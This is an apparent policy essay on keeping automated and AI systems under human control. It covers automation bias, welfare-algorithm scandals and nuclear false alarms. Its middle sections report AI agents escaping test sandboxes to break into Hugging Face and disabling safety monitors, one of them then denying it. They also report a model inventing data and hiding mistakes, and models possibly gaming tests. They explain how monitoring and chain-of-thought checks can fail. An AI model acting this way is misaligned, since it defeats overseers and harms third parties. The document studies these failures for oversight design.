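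The number of alerts creates a similar problem. The detector described earlier would flag about 101,000 people a week. Checking each for ten minutes would take about 480 full-time officers, while spending two days on each would take more than 40,000, so the ministry would probably settle for ten minutes. Officers who see 99 false alarms for every real one will get used to dismissing alerts. When they dismiss a real one, parliament will have an argument for taking the decision away from them.

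A system that is right more often causes the opposite problem, automation bias, which is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

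| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the cases wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The comparison is with radiologists who received correct suggestions, not with radiologists working alone, so part of the gap is probably due to correct suggestions helping them.

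*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* measured how accurately people read X-rays before and after they saw an AI's feedback. Correct feedback raised accuracy by 13.4 percentage points. Wrong feedback lowered it by 4.8 points, or by 9.6 points among students. On these figures, the AI would improve average accuracy as long as it was right more than about a quarter of the time. A hospital could therefore have a good reason to keep the AI even though it sometimes led staff to change a right answer to a wrong one.

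People are least likely to catch a machine's errors when it has generally been reliable, when they are juggling several tasks, and near the end of a shift, according to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*. An office handling alerts all night would often meet all three conditions. Asking the system to explain itself may not help. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations can increase trust in wrong recommendations, and that people defer more when an answer is harder to verify.

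Automation bias can also make people overlook what a system has missed. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes following bad advice from failing to act because the AI gave no prompt. Officers might stop investigating people with low scores, even those a neighbour had reported. Training could reduce the bias somewhat. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, an experiment with 175 students playing clinicians, warnings helped. Nearly all of this evidence concerns medicine, however, and police officers may behave differently.

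Fear of blame pushes officials in the same direction. Suppose an officer expects that ignoring a true warning would damage her career a thousand times as much as freezing an innocent person's account. The safest choice for her career is then to approve any freeze where the chance of an attack is above about 0.1%. A typical flag has a 1% chance of being right, so she approves all of them. Since her review doesn't stop any freezes, her employer may decide to automate her job.

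Competition makes it harder for one institution to refuse to let its systems act. If one bank freezes suspicious transfers automatically and another waits for an officer, thieves will move to the slower bank until it automates too to stem its losses. Armies face the same pressure with higher stakes, especially in warning of a nuclear attack, when leaders may have only minutes to respond. Gwern cites signs that the people overseeing American drones were starting to approve decisions without scrutiny. Gwern concedes that law and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to remain.

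### Predictions that work as commands

A system can also gain power without new permissions if people treat its predictions as instructions. In *Prophecy, Prediction, and Power with Carissa Véliz* (McBrien, Véliz and Patja, 2026), the philosopher Carissa Véliz argues that many predictions are "veiled commands". Telling someone it will rain is also telling them to take an umbrella. If a financial agency predicts a country will be in trouble, investors flee. Véliz is particularly worried about predictions used in sentencing and bail, because they affect people who have little chance to answer back.

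A prediction works as a command only if the people who receive it have to obey it or have little reason not to. Anyone can ignore a weather forecast, but a station commander with standing orders to send a car whenever a score passes 90 has to send one. An officer who fears losing her job if she ignores the score has little more choice.

Véliz also objects that nobody can argue with a prediction, because predictions are not facts that anyone can verify. This goes too far for predictions in bulk, since analysts can check whether about 17% of the people given a 17% chance of funding fighters by the alert system did fund them. But the objection is a good one for any single person. A man who sends money to his relatives can't refute his 17% score by proving his innocence, because a 17% score already means an 83% chance that he is innocent.

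Predictions can also protect the people who use them from blame. Véliz says that opaque methods help big technology companies avoid accountability by claiming "it wasn't me. It was the algorithm." A government could use the same excuse, though the public may not accept it. In 2020, the British government cancelled school exams because of the pandemic and used an algorithm to predict students' grades. Students protested in the streets, and the government abandoned the results four days after publishing them. Véliz thinks the students protested because the case was so collective and public. People harmed by an algorithm usually don't know it, or are too isolated to organise.

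### Who could have stopped it?

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, harmed people one at a time. It used a simple calculation to find welfare recipients who had supposedly under-reported their earnings. The software took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and correctly reported no income while claiming benefits. The software would assume she had earned A$1,000 every fortnight, and the government would demand money back unless she could prove otherwise.

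Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that this might be unlawful without new legislation. Members of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals ruled against income averaging in 2017, but the department didn't appeal, so no higher court had to consider the scheme as a whole. Ministers, who were counting on large savings, kept it going until November 2019, when the government was about to lose a test case in the Federal Court. That court later found the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. In 2023 a royal commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

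In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. A parent who couldn't document a small part of her costs might have to repay the whole year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. From 2013 the authority used a self-learning model to help choose which applications officials should check. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the officials weren't told why the model had given a family a high score. The Dutch data protection authority found the tax authority's use of nationality data unlawful and discriminatory.

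Dutch officials had the power to stop this, and in 2017 both an internal lawyer and the national ombudsman told them that parents were being treated unfairly. But the highest administrative court kept approving the all-or-nothing repayments until October 2019. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry concluded that the affair had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law, and blamed the government, parliament and the courts. The government resigned a month later. The software was only part of the problem, since much of the harm came from a harsh law and officials who enforced it harshly.

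Michigan went further and let software decide who had committed fraud. From October 2013 its MiDAS system compared unemployment claims with employers' records and sent questionnaires about discrepancies. Many claimants no longer used the online accounts where the questionnaires arrived, and the system treated their failure to reply as evidence against them. The state demanded the money back with a penalty of up to four times the amount. Many people learned of the accusation only when the state seized their wages or tax refunds, after the deadline for appeal.

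Michigan ended the fully automatic findings in 2015, after nearly two years, as lawsuits and complaints mounted. The state's review later found that 85% of about 40,000 automatic fraud findings were wrong. Of about 22,600 other findings that had involved some human judgement, 44% were wrong. The human checks still missed far too many errors. They seem to have helped, although the two groups of cases may have differed.

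The Lavender case is more disputed. In April 2024 the magazine +972 and the news site Local Call reported, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, that the Israeli military had used an AI system called Lavender to mark up to 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. The officers said the army approved its widespread use after staff checked a sample of its output by hand and found it about 90% accurate. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mostly to check that the target was a man. At that pace, one person could review all 37,000 in about 206 hours.

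The military denied using AI to identify terrorists. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the rules of international law. No public court ruling or inquiry has settled which account is right. If the officers' account is correct, thousands of people on the list were not militants, and the people best placed to stop the strikes were junior officers who had 20 seconds to check each target. Civilians on the list could not appeal, because they didn't know they were on it.

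In the Baltimore school case, police came even though a human check had worked. According to the principal's letter to families, security staff reviewed the camera alert about Taki Allen and cancelled it after finding no weapon. The principal didn't realise it had been cancelled and reported it to the school's police officer, who called for support. Allen was waiting for a lift home after football practice when police ordered him to the ground, according to ICWA. They could see their mistake after searching him, but a frightened teenager who ran or reached into his pocket might have died first.

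### Is the danger power or capability?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that danger comes from power, the ability to change one's surroundings, rather than from intelligence, and that people can withhold power from a system however capable it becomes. They expect organisations to be careful in high-stakes work, partly because regulators require it and partly because companies that release unsafe products often face consequences. They add that people can keep control without approving every decision, for example by auditing a system, limiting its access to what its task requires, and building in circuit breakers that halt it when something looks wrong.

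The cases support much of this. Robodebt did its damage with arithmetic a schoolchild could do, because the government had given that arithmetic the power to create debts. More intelligent software would probably have caused less harm. Institutions also took the power back in every civilian case, though at very different speeds:

| System | Time before it stopped | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|
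| British exam grades | 4 days | Mass protests |
| Michigan's automatic fraud findings | Nearly 2 years | Lawsuits and complaints |
| Robodebt | More than 4 years | A Federal Court case |
| Dutch all-or-nothing repayments | At least 5 years | Parents, journalists, MPs and a change of mind by the courts |

The Baltimore alert lasted less than an hour, and there is no public record of the Israeli military withdrawing Lavender.

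The cases give less support to the idea that organisations will be careful from the start. A carmaker whose software kills people loses customers and pays damages, but the Australian government's mistakes brought it money for years from poor people with little political influence. Institutions are much more likely to withhold power from a system if its errors hurt the institution or people it can't ignore. Errors in a system that monitors suspected terrorists would mostly hurt people whom few politicians want to defend.

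Capability and power are also harder to separate than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. Officials give a system power because they think it works, so a more capable system will tend to get more power. In the officers' account of Lavender, for example, the army relaxed its checks after a sample showed 90% accuracy.

### A system that is usually right

Ordinary people could prove that the civilian systems had made mistakes. Australians had payslips, Dutch parents had invoices, and Allen had an empty packet of crisps. Someone arrested for an attack that the alert system predicted he would commit next week has no similar evidence. If the system were right about 99 in 100 of the people it flagged, there would also be few innocent victims to find each other, and most of the public would assume that each of them was guilty.

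Human review would then lose much of its value, even with careful reviewers. Suppose an officer judges cases correctly 90% of the time, the system does so 99% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the officer is right only about one time in 12. She would usually do better to defer to the system, and a ministry that counted her mistakes would tell her to. Deferring would be a reasonable decision made after checking the case, not automation bias, but it would let through nearly all of the system's remaining errors. To catch them, she would need information that the system lacks, such as what she learned from interviewing the suspect.

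A system is also easier to abandon when people have an alternative. When Britain dropped its predicted grades, it could use teachers' assessments instead, and Australian officials could go back to asking for payslips. A ministry that had dismissed its investigators ten years earlier would have almost nothing to replace its alert system. It would also be blamed if it switched the system off and an attack followed, whereas few people would hear about an innocent man imprisoned because of a false alert.

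A government can withhold power from a system much more easily before it depends on that system than afterwards. It could keep enough investigators to work without the system, and have them practise doing so for a week every year. Parliament could also make each of the system's powers expire unless members voted to renew it. These precautions would cost money every year, and a long run of prevented attacks would make them look increasingly wasteful.

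## Could its designers detect false reports and stop the system?

A parliament that can cancel the alert system's powers still has to find out when it should. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, wrote in 1959 that being able to change a machine's course is not enough if people lack the information that would make them consider doing so (quoted in Yampolskiy, 2023, *Unmonitorability of Artificial Intelligence*). In several of the incidents that AI developers disclosed in 2026, people took weeks or months to notice the problem and then began stopping the system within a day. Officials can also know that a system is wrong but be unable to do without it.

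### The diamond in the vault

In a 2021 report for the non-profit Alignment Research Center, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described a problem they called eliciting latent knowledge. Latent knowledge is what a model represents internally but may not report.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives the example of an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of cameras and locks. Part of the AI is a predictor, which learns to forecast what the cameras will show after any sequence of actions. To do this well, it has to keep track of things that no camera shows, such as where a thief went after leaving the frame. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera. The predictor correctly forecasts images of a diamond on its stand, and the owner sees only those images. The predictor's internal numbers may also represent that the diamond is gone, because it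 needs that fact to forecast what the camera will show if the photograph falls over.

Designers could train a second component, a reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" They would train it on cases where they think they know the answer. But two kinds of reporter would do equally well in this training: an honest one that translates what the predictor represents into an answer, and one that works out what a person looking at the images would believe and gives that answer. Their answers differ only when the images would fool a person, which is when the owner wanted a reporter's help.

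Mistakes in the training data make this worse. Suppose people label 100,000 cases and thieves have fooled them in 100. The honest reporter gets 100 answers marked wrong, while the one that imitates people's beliefs gets a perfect score. Training then favours the imitator. Leaving out the 100 cases would fix this, but only someone who knew about the thefts could pick them out.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu considered many ways of making training prefer the honest reporter, and looked for a case where each would fail. For example, developers might penalise slow reporters, because imitating a person's reasoning should take more computation than looking up one fact. This fails if the predictor describes the vault in terms very unlike ours, perhaps as billions of interacting particles, so that finding the diamond in that description takes more computation than the imitation. They wanted a method that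 would work even in the worst case, so these failures don't show that ordinary training would produce the imitator. It might well produce an honest reporter, but nobody could tell from the training scores. LawZero hopes to avoid the problem by training its predictor to separate what people claim from what is true, though the predictor would have to apply that distinction to questions nobody can check.

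### A state that sees through one system

Suppose a smuggling ring bribes the company that maintains a port's sensors to make the gate records look normal. The alert system also has fuel purchases and phone data from the area, and its internal state comes to represent that something is wrong. A minister asks the system whether the port is secure. If the ministry trained the system's answers on the verdicts of past investigators, and those investigators would have read the gate records and found nothing wrong, then "yes" is the answer with the best training score, and the system can give it without having a hidden goal.

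The owner of the vault can check a report by walking in and looking. A state can check reports about the port as long as it has inspectors, local police and journalists who get their information independently of the alert system. If it relies on that system for nearly everything, officials end up judging the system's accuracy by its own output.

Random inspections are a fairly cheap way to catch false reports. Suppose the system covers 2,000 sensitive sites and wrongly reports that ten of them are secure. If inspectors visit 100 random sites a month, they have about a 40% chance of finding at least one of the ten in the first month and about 95% within six months. This works only if the inspectors go in person and don't use the system's scores to choose sites. Isolated errors are much harder to catch. If the system misreported a single site, a year of inspections would miss it more than half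 the time. Inspections also couldn't check most forecasts about individuals, because inspectors can't observe people's intentions.

### Can developers test whether a model is honest?

Researchers have made progress in measuring deception, at least in situations they build themselves. In OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), the company and Apollo Research tested for covert actions, which they defined as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to a task. They then trained two models, o3 and o4-mini, to read and reason about rules against scheming before acting. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

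A thirtyfold reduction is impressive, but OpenAI warned that the models might also have become better at recognising tests. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test would get the same test results as an honest one. Rare but serious failures remained.

OpenAI reports further improvement since then, with GPT-6 Astra receiving about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. But the flags cover only what the monitors caught, and one important kind of monitoring has become less reliable. Developers often look for signs of deception in the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Transformer quotes OpenAI acknowledging that Astra's ability to control this reasoning makes the reasoning less trustworthy as evidence of alignment.

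Asking a model about its own conduct is an even weaker check. In January 2026 an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 attacked a real organisation's computer during a badly configured test. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'* reports that when Anthropic later questioned the model, the model said 79% of the time that the computer was a target built for the exercise, and otherwise that it was a real machine but still part of the exercise. It never said that the computer probably belonged to an unrelated third party, which was the truth. The model may not have been lying, but its answers would have misled anyone who relied on them.

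Uuk and colleagues recommend testing what models do instead of asking them about themselves. Of the eight properties they assessed, strategic deception had the broadest evidence, with seven assessments, but they could not determine whether the models were pursuing a goal or matching patterns in an artificial prompt.

Perhaps the most relevant failure for a monitoring system is one that OpenAI disclosed in September. IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) describes a model that couldn't find earnings figures for a county in California, made some up, and presented them as data from the source the user had asked for. During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, many copies of the model also wrote themselves notes to conceal mistakes from the user. A minister who reads a one-page summary of 40 sources would probably miss the invented figures, though someone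 who opened the original source would find them quickly.

None of this work solves the problem of the vault. In honesty tests, researchers usually know the truth because they built the situation, so they can recognise a false answer. Christiano, Cotra and Xu asked about false answers that would fool the researchers too. More outside scrutiny may help. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November 2026 OpenAI agreed to give four organisations deep access to its models. One of them, Apollo, will assess whether the models could covertly work against their developers and whether existing safeguards would detect this. Another, Goodfire, will analyse models while they are still in training.

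### Does mathematics rule out control?

Some researchers have argued that nobody could reliably contain a sufficiently capable AI, however good the tests became. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or will run for ever. In 2021 Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues used this result to argue that perfect containment of a superintelligence is impossible. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

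1. Suppose we had a perfect checker, which could tell for any program whether running it would harm people.
2. Take any harmless calculation, and write a new program that runs the calculation and does something harmful if it ever finishes.
3. The new program harms people exactly when the calculation stops. By checking the new program, we could therefore tell whether the calculation stops.
4. We could do this for every calculation, which Turing proved impossible. So there is no perfect checker.

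Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could run any program, so containing it would require a checker that works on every program.

The proof rules out a checker that is right about every possible program, but it doesn't rule out checking one particular program correctly, and a ministry can choose which program it runs. Suppose it chooses one that reads a record, does a fixed number of multiplications, prints a whole number from 0 to 100 and stops. An engineer can prove that this program will always stop and will never print anything else, without understanding what the multiplications mean. The ministry could also use a checker that approves only programs it can prove to be within the rules. Because of Turing's result, such a checker would have to reject some harmless programs, but the ministry could accept that.

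This reply has limits. The engineer's proof covers the number on the screen, but not what a station commander does after reading it. Every new connection, such as the link that lets the system freeze accounts, adds to what engineers have to prove. If the ministry lets the system write and run its own code, engineers can no longer examine one fixed program, and they face a situation like the one Alfonseca and colleagues described.

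*On monitorability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2024) defines an AI as monitorable if people can observe and understand it well enough to identify dangerous capabilities and intervene before they cause harm. Monitorability is high only if the monitor can accurately predict, for every input, which advanced capabilities may appear. Yampolskiy argues that this is impossible for advanced AI, even if the monitor is itself an AI, because new capabilities emerge from interactions between parts that each looked safe. Human monitors also react too slowly.

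Under the formal definition, the monitor must consider every combination of capabilities, which means about a million combinations for 20 possible capabilities. But a monitor who could judge each capability separately would need only 20 judgements, so the number of combinations is weak evidence that monitoring is infeasible. The unexpected emergence of capabilities is a better reason for doubt, since developers have often been surprised by what their models could do. Yampolskiy allows that some specific capabilities may be predictable while others are not.

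Even so, people can limit harm they cannot foresee. A bank doesn't know every way a cashier might steal, but it can restrict how much cash each cashier handles. If Yampolskiy is right, the ministry should rely less on predicting the alert system's future abilities and more on limits that work whatever those abilities turn out to be.

### What the incidents of 2026 showed

The best-documented incident happened in July. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for answers. An OpenAI team had seen warning signs in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem on 5 July didn't realise how significant those signs were. Hugging Face publicly reported the intrusion on 16 July. Three days later, an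 alert at OpenAI led to an investigation, and the company began stopping the tests.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar experience on a smaller scale. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* reports that agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. The institute had deliberately given them internet access, and the developers' usual cyber safeguards were off. It noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour, and found no resulting harm. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 recorded actions, according to the Hindustan Times.

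More disclosures followed in the autumn. On 9 October, Anthropic (2026) reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude models had, among other things, submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around restrictions on data. Anthropic judged that these cases had minimal real-world impact. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated two further incidents critical but did not discover or disclose them until months afterwards. According to *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (The Korea Times, 2026), OpenAI said on 20 October that two coding agents had disabled or weakened safety monitoring and that one had denied it. In November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had prepared to copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but never did so.

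The delays are more striking than the harm:

| Incident | When it began | When the developer recognised it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity that led to the Hugging Face intrusion | May | 19–20 July | About 2 months |
| Earliest of three cases where Claude models accessed outside systems | April | Late July | About 3 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6's attack on a third party | January | August | About 7 months |
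| False homicide tip that Claude sent to Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | 72 days |

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it recognised the April cases. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes the police tip and reports that the police had filtered it out as spam.

The January attack took longest to find because Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed some relevant files. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a larger search of about 481 million transcripts. A simple filter flagged 9.2 million of them, Claude reviewed those, and the search found no other case as serious. No human team could have read so many, so companies will probably have to use AI to check AI. This is risky because AI agents altered records and mislabelled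 transcripts in case studies that Anthropic published in 2026.

All of these systems were agents with tools, so their behavior isn't evidence about pure predictors. OpenAI attributes the July intrusion partly to agents that would not give up on tasks they couldn't do. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other were among those 198. A predictor that only outputs scores has no unfinished task to pursue and can't break into anything. The incidents are more relevant to the later alert system, which can freeze accounts, especially if the ministry builds it on a general-purpose agent.

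The delays are more relevant to a predictor, because they came from how people did the monitoring. People could miss its failures just as easily if a warning didn't reach the right manager or a search left out some files. Those failures might even stay hidden for longer. Hugging Face had its own reasons to notice an intruder, but nobody gets an alarm when a system wrongly reports that a port is secure.

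### Limits that work without understanding the model

The most useful limits hold even if the designers have misunderstood the system. The ministry could let the model produce only scores and give the power to freeze accounts to a separate, much simpler program that the model cannot change. If that program freezes at most 200 accounts a day, the alert system can freeze at most 1,400 people's accounts in its first week instead of 100,000, even if nobody knows which scores are wrong.

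Expiring permissions limit the harm further. If every automatic freeze ends after two days unless an officer renews it, no more than 400 can be in force without an officer's approval. The same program could build up 73,000 freezes in a year if they had no end date.

Expiry also stops parts of a large system that would otherwise keep working after its operators try to stop it. A Eurasia Review article describes a hypothetical military logistics system whose operator suspends its authority to redirect shipments. The screen confirms the order, but another software agent keeps redirecting shipments through a separate service. Similarly, after the alert system was stopped, banks would still have the previous day's list of suspects, and station commanders would still have their standing orders. A ministry that had to cancel each of these would probably forget some. If all the lists and orders expired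 after a day, they would stop working even if the cancellation never arrived.

Caps and expiry dates have drawbacks in an emergency. If a gang empties 5,000 accounts in one night, a program that can freeze only 200 will look inadequate, and the minister will be under pressure to raise the limit. Expiry dates also achieve little if officers renew everything by clicking a box, so each renewal should require evidence from outside the system. Neither measure protects against a false report that all is well, because the system can withhold a warning without permission. To detect such reports, the ministry needs independent sensors and the random inspections described above.

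Some automatic limits can act faster than people. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that watches for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. The program blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. The ministry could similarly use a rule that halts all freezes if their number suddenly doubles.

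Eurasia Review suggests judging whether a stop comes in time by adding up the time each step takes, from detecting the problem to confirming that the intervention worked. Suppose a wave of wrong freezes would start a bank run after six hours. The ministry needs four hours to notice, two to decide, and one to reach every bank and confirm that the freezes have stopped, so it is an hour late. Halving the time to notice would save two hours, enough to stop the freezes before the run, while halving the last step would save only half an hour. Most of the delay in the 2026 incidents also came before anyone decided to stop anything, so a ministry would usually do better to spend money on detection than on a quicker switch.

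Sometimes officials won't know whether they are in control, because a log is missing or two records conflict. Eurasia Review argues that in high-stakes work the organisation should have to show that it can still enforce its limits, and should reduce the system's permissions if it can't, rather than carry on until somebody proves there is a problem. This seems right for the power to freeze accounts, but less clearly right for the power to issue warnings, since people could die without them.

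### When a shutdown is possible but unaffordable

Many proposals for controlling AI focus on whether people have an off switch. The Straits Times' *Are we losing control of AI?*, for example, describes a bill in the US Congress that would require developers of advanced AI to keep the technical ability to turn it off. The alert system would meet this requirement because an engineer could cut its power in a minute, but a government might still never turn it off.

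Suppose that without the system, the country would lose an extra $500 million a month to fraud and violence, and would need 24 months to hire and train enough investigators to replace it. Switching it off would then cost $12 billion. Suppose also that officials suspect a hidden fault that would eventually do $100 billion of damage. On cost alone, they should switch the system off only if they think the chance of such a fault is above 12%. If the ministry had kept enough investigators to recover in three months, the cost would be $1.5 billion and the threshold only 1.5%.

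Dependence therefore means that officials need more evidence before a shutdown makes sense. It also makes that evidence harder to get, because the ministry dismissed the investigators who could have found the fault. Ten years earlier, a few detectives might have visited the port and raised the suspicion from 1% to 20%. Without them, the suspicion stays at 1%, and keeping the system on remains the reasonable choice every year, even if the fault is real.

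Rehearsals can help with both problems. The ministry could go beyond practice exercises and switch off the system in one province at a time for a month, with investigators taking over. This would show the actual effects of a shutdown, which may be much milder than officials fear. The investigators' findings would also provide an independent check on the system's reports. If they found serious crimes that the system had been missing for years, the minister would learn this while the system was still running in the other provinces.

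A rehearsal in one province is an imperfect test of a national shutdown. The province can borrow staff from its neighbours, which it couldn't do if they all lost the system at once, and criminals might move there if they learned the schedule. Some systems are also much harder to switch off for a rehearsal. A government can probably tolerate a month of worse fraud detection in one province, but few generals would agree to go a month without missile warning.

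## Could an AI warning system start a war?

AI could help start a nuclear war in two ways. First, a warning system might report an attack that isn't happening. A nuclear missile can cross the world in about half an hour, so warning systems must run continuously, and leaders would have only minutes to respond. Second, AI might track a country's missiles so well that its leaders fear losing them in an attack and launch early. The AI wouldn't need goals of its own or control of any weapon in either case.

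### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

By the 1970s, American satellites could give 25 to 30 minutes' warning of a Soviet missile attack, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Radar gave only three to seven minutes' warning of missiles launched from submarines near the coast. Officers needed part of any warning time to check the report, and a president would have had three to seven minutes to order retaliation.

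On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for attacks, falsely showed Soviet missiles on their way, 1,400 of them according to the National Security Archive. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) explains that the pattern matched an all-out attack on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. Bomber crews boarded their planes, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. Six minutes later, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists, satellites had still not confirmed any missiles, and leaders decided against retaliation. The simulated attack came from software for testing NORAD's computers, which had somehow reached the live displays. NORAD never reproduced the exact failure.

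*Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs the alarms from declassified documents. At 2:25 a.m. on 3 June, a display at the Strategic Air Command, which ran the US nuclear bombers, showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200. Bomber crews started their engines, although NORAD reported that no sensor had detected anything. The display cleared, then showed 2,020 land-based missiles. A display at the Pentagon showed 220 missiles that had supposedly already landed.

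Officers nevertheless called a higher-level conference, and an airborne command post in the Pacific took off. The alert lasted 33 minutes. A chip costing less than 50 cents had been replacing zeros with 2s in routine messages that should have reported no missiles. Three days later, while NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault, the alarm recurred and crews started their engines again.

During one of these alarms, an aide woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, and told him that 250 missiles were coming. A second call raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling the president when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive dates this to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980.

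The Soviet Union had its own false alarm on 26 September 1983. A satellite reported one American missile launch, then four more, and Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov had to decide whether the warning was real. Forden, Podvig and Postol (*False alarm, nuclear danger*, 2000) think the satellite had seen sunlight reflecting off high clouds above a missile base in Montana. Soviet radars could give at most 15 minutes' warning, and the military had brought the satellites into service that year to give leaders about 30.

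Petrov took no action because he reasoned that nobody would start a war with only five missiles. He also didn't fully trust such a new system, as WGBH's *Stanislav Petrov, 'The Man Who Saved The World,' Dies At 77* (2017) recounts. Ground radar showed nothing unusual, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*.

People caught all of these errors before doing anything irreversible. Harold Brown, the American defence secretary, assured President Carter that "human safeguards" would keep false alarms from getting out of hand. The political scientist Scott Sagan has been less confident, because officials might have reacted more strongly if an alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. A real test could cause alarm by itself. In March 1980, NORAD detected Soviet launches from the Kuril Islands, and one missile's possible path included Alaska, Canada and the tip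 of Oregon. Odom (1980) reported in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that this triggered the same higher-level conference.

### Would an AI have the same doubts?

A country might replace its separate displays with an AI that combines satellite, radar and intelligence data into one estimate, such as a 96% chance that an attack is under way. The AI might recognise an unusual attack better than a tired officer would. It could learn that a country is unlikely to start a war with only five missiles, and infer from the absence of explosions that 220 missiles had not landed.

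But the AI would have to learn what an attack looks like mostly from exercises and simulations. Geist and Lohn (2018) point out in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* that there has never been a nuclear exchange to provide real data. A simulation of this kind caused the 1979 alarm, and an AI trained on similar ones might have been more certain than the officers that the attack was real.

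The officers' best reason to doubt the warning in 1979 was that other sensors showed nothing. An AI could also compare sensors, but merging all their data in one program creates a new way for every display to be wrong at once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that satellites and radars each falsely report a large attack on one day in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both will do so on the same day about once in 2,700 years. If a fault in the merging program makes every display falsely show an attack on one day in 10,000, that will happen about once in 27 years.

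Officers could protect themselves by keeping the original sensor readings on a separate screen, but only if they used those readings. In June 1980, officers had direct data from some of the sensors alongside the faulty display, but still gave the display a lot of weight. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* asks how they would have treated an impressive assessment from an AI instead of a few odd numbers. Phoning NORAD might not have helped if nobody there knew how the AI had reached its answer.

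Officers using a reliable AI would also lack Petrov's distrust of new equipment. In 1979 and 1980, American command centres held 1,500 to 2,000 routine conferences a year about missile events and judged fewer than 100 of the events a year to be possible threats to North America. If an AI assessed every such event correctly for ten years, automation bias would make officers less likely to question it. But that record would be weak evidence of how the AI would respond to a fault it had never encountered. Because real attacks are so rare, any alarm it raised would still probably be false.

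Geist and Lohn describe how an enemy might also try to deceive the warning system by tampering with its training data or moving forces in a pattern that it misreads. This could cause a false alarm, or tempt the enemy to strike first in the belief that the AI would mistake the attack for something harmless.

### When accurate tracking is the danger

Many nuclear powers keep some of their missiles on trucks or submarines, because moving weapons are hard to find. An attacker who can't destroy them all has to expect retaliation. The owner can also wait before launching in a crisis, because enough missiles will survive a first strike to retaliate.

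AI that found these missiles would weaken both of those reasons for restraint. A government that expected to lose its missiles might launch them while it still could. Its rival, knowing this, would have more reason to strike first. Geist and Lohn, drawing on three workshops held by the research organisation RAND in 2017, argue that the tracking could have this effect even if it didn't work, as long as it looked good enough to frighten the other side.

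A successful strike would be hard to achieve. Suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers and an attacker has a 95% chance of finding and destroying each one. On average five would survive, and if the outcomes were independent, the chance of destroying all 100 would be only about 0.6%. Even at 99% per launcher, it would be about 37%. Few leaders would take that risk, but the defending country's leaders don't know the attacker's true success rate and may not want to rely on the attacker being cautious.

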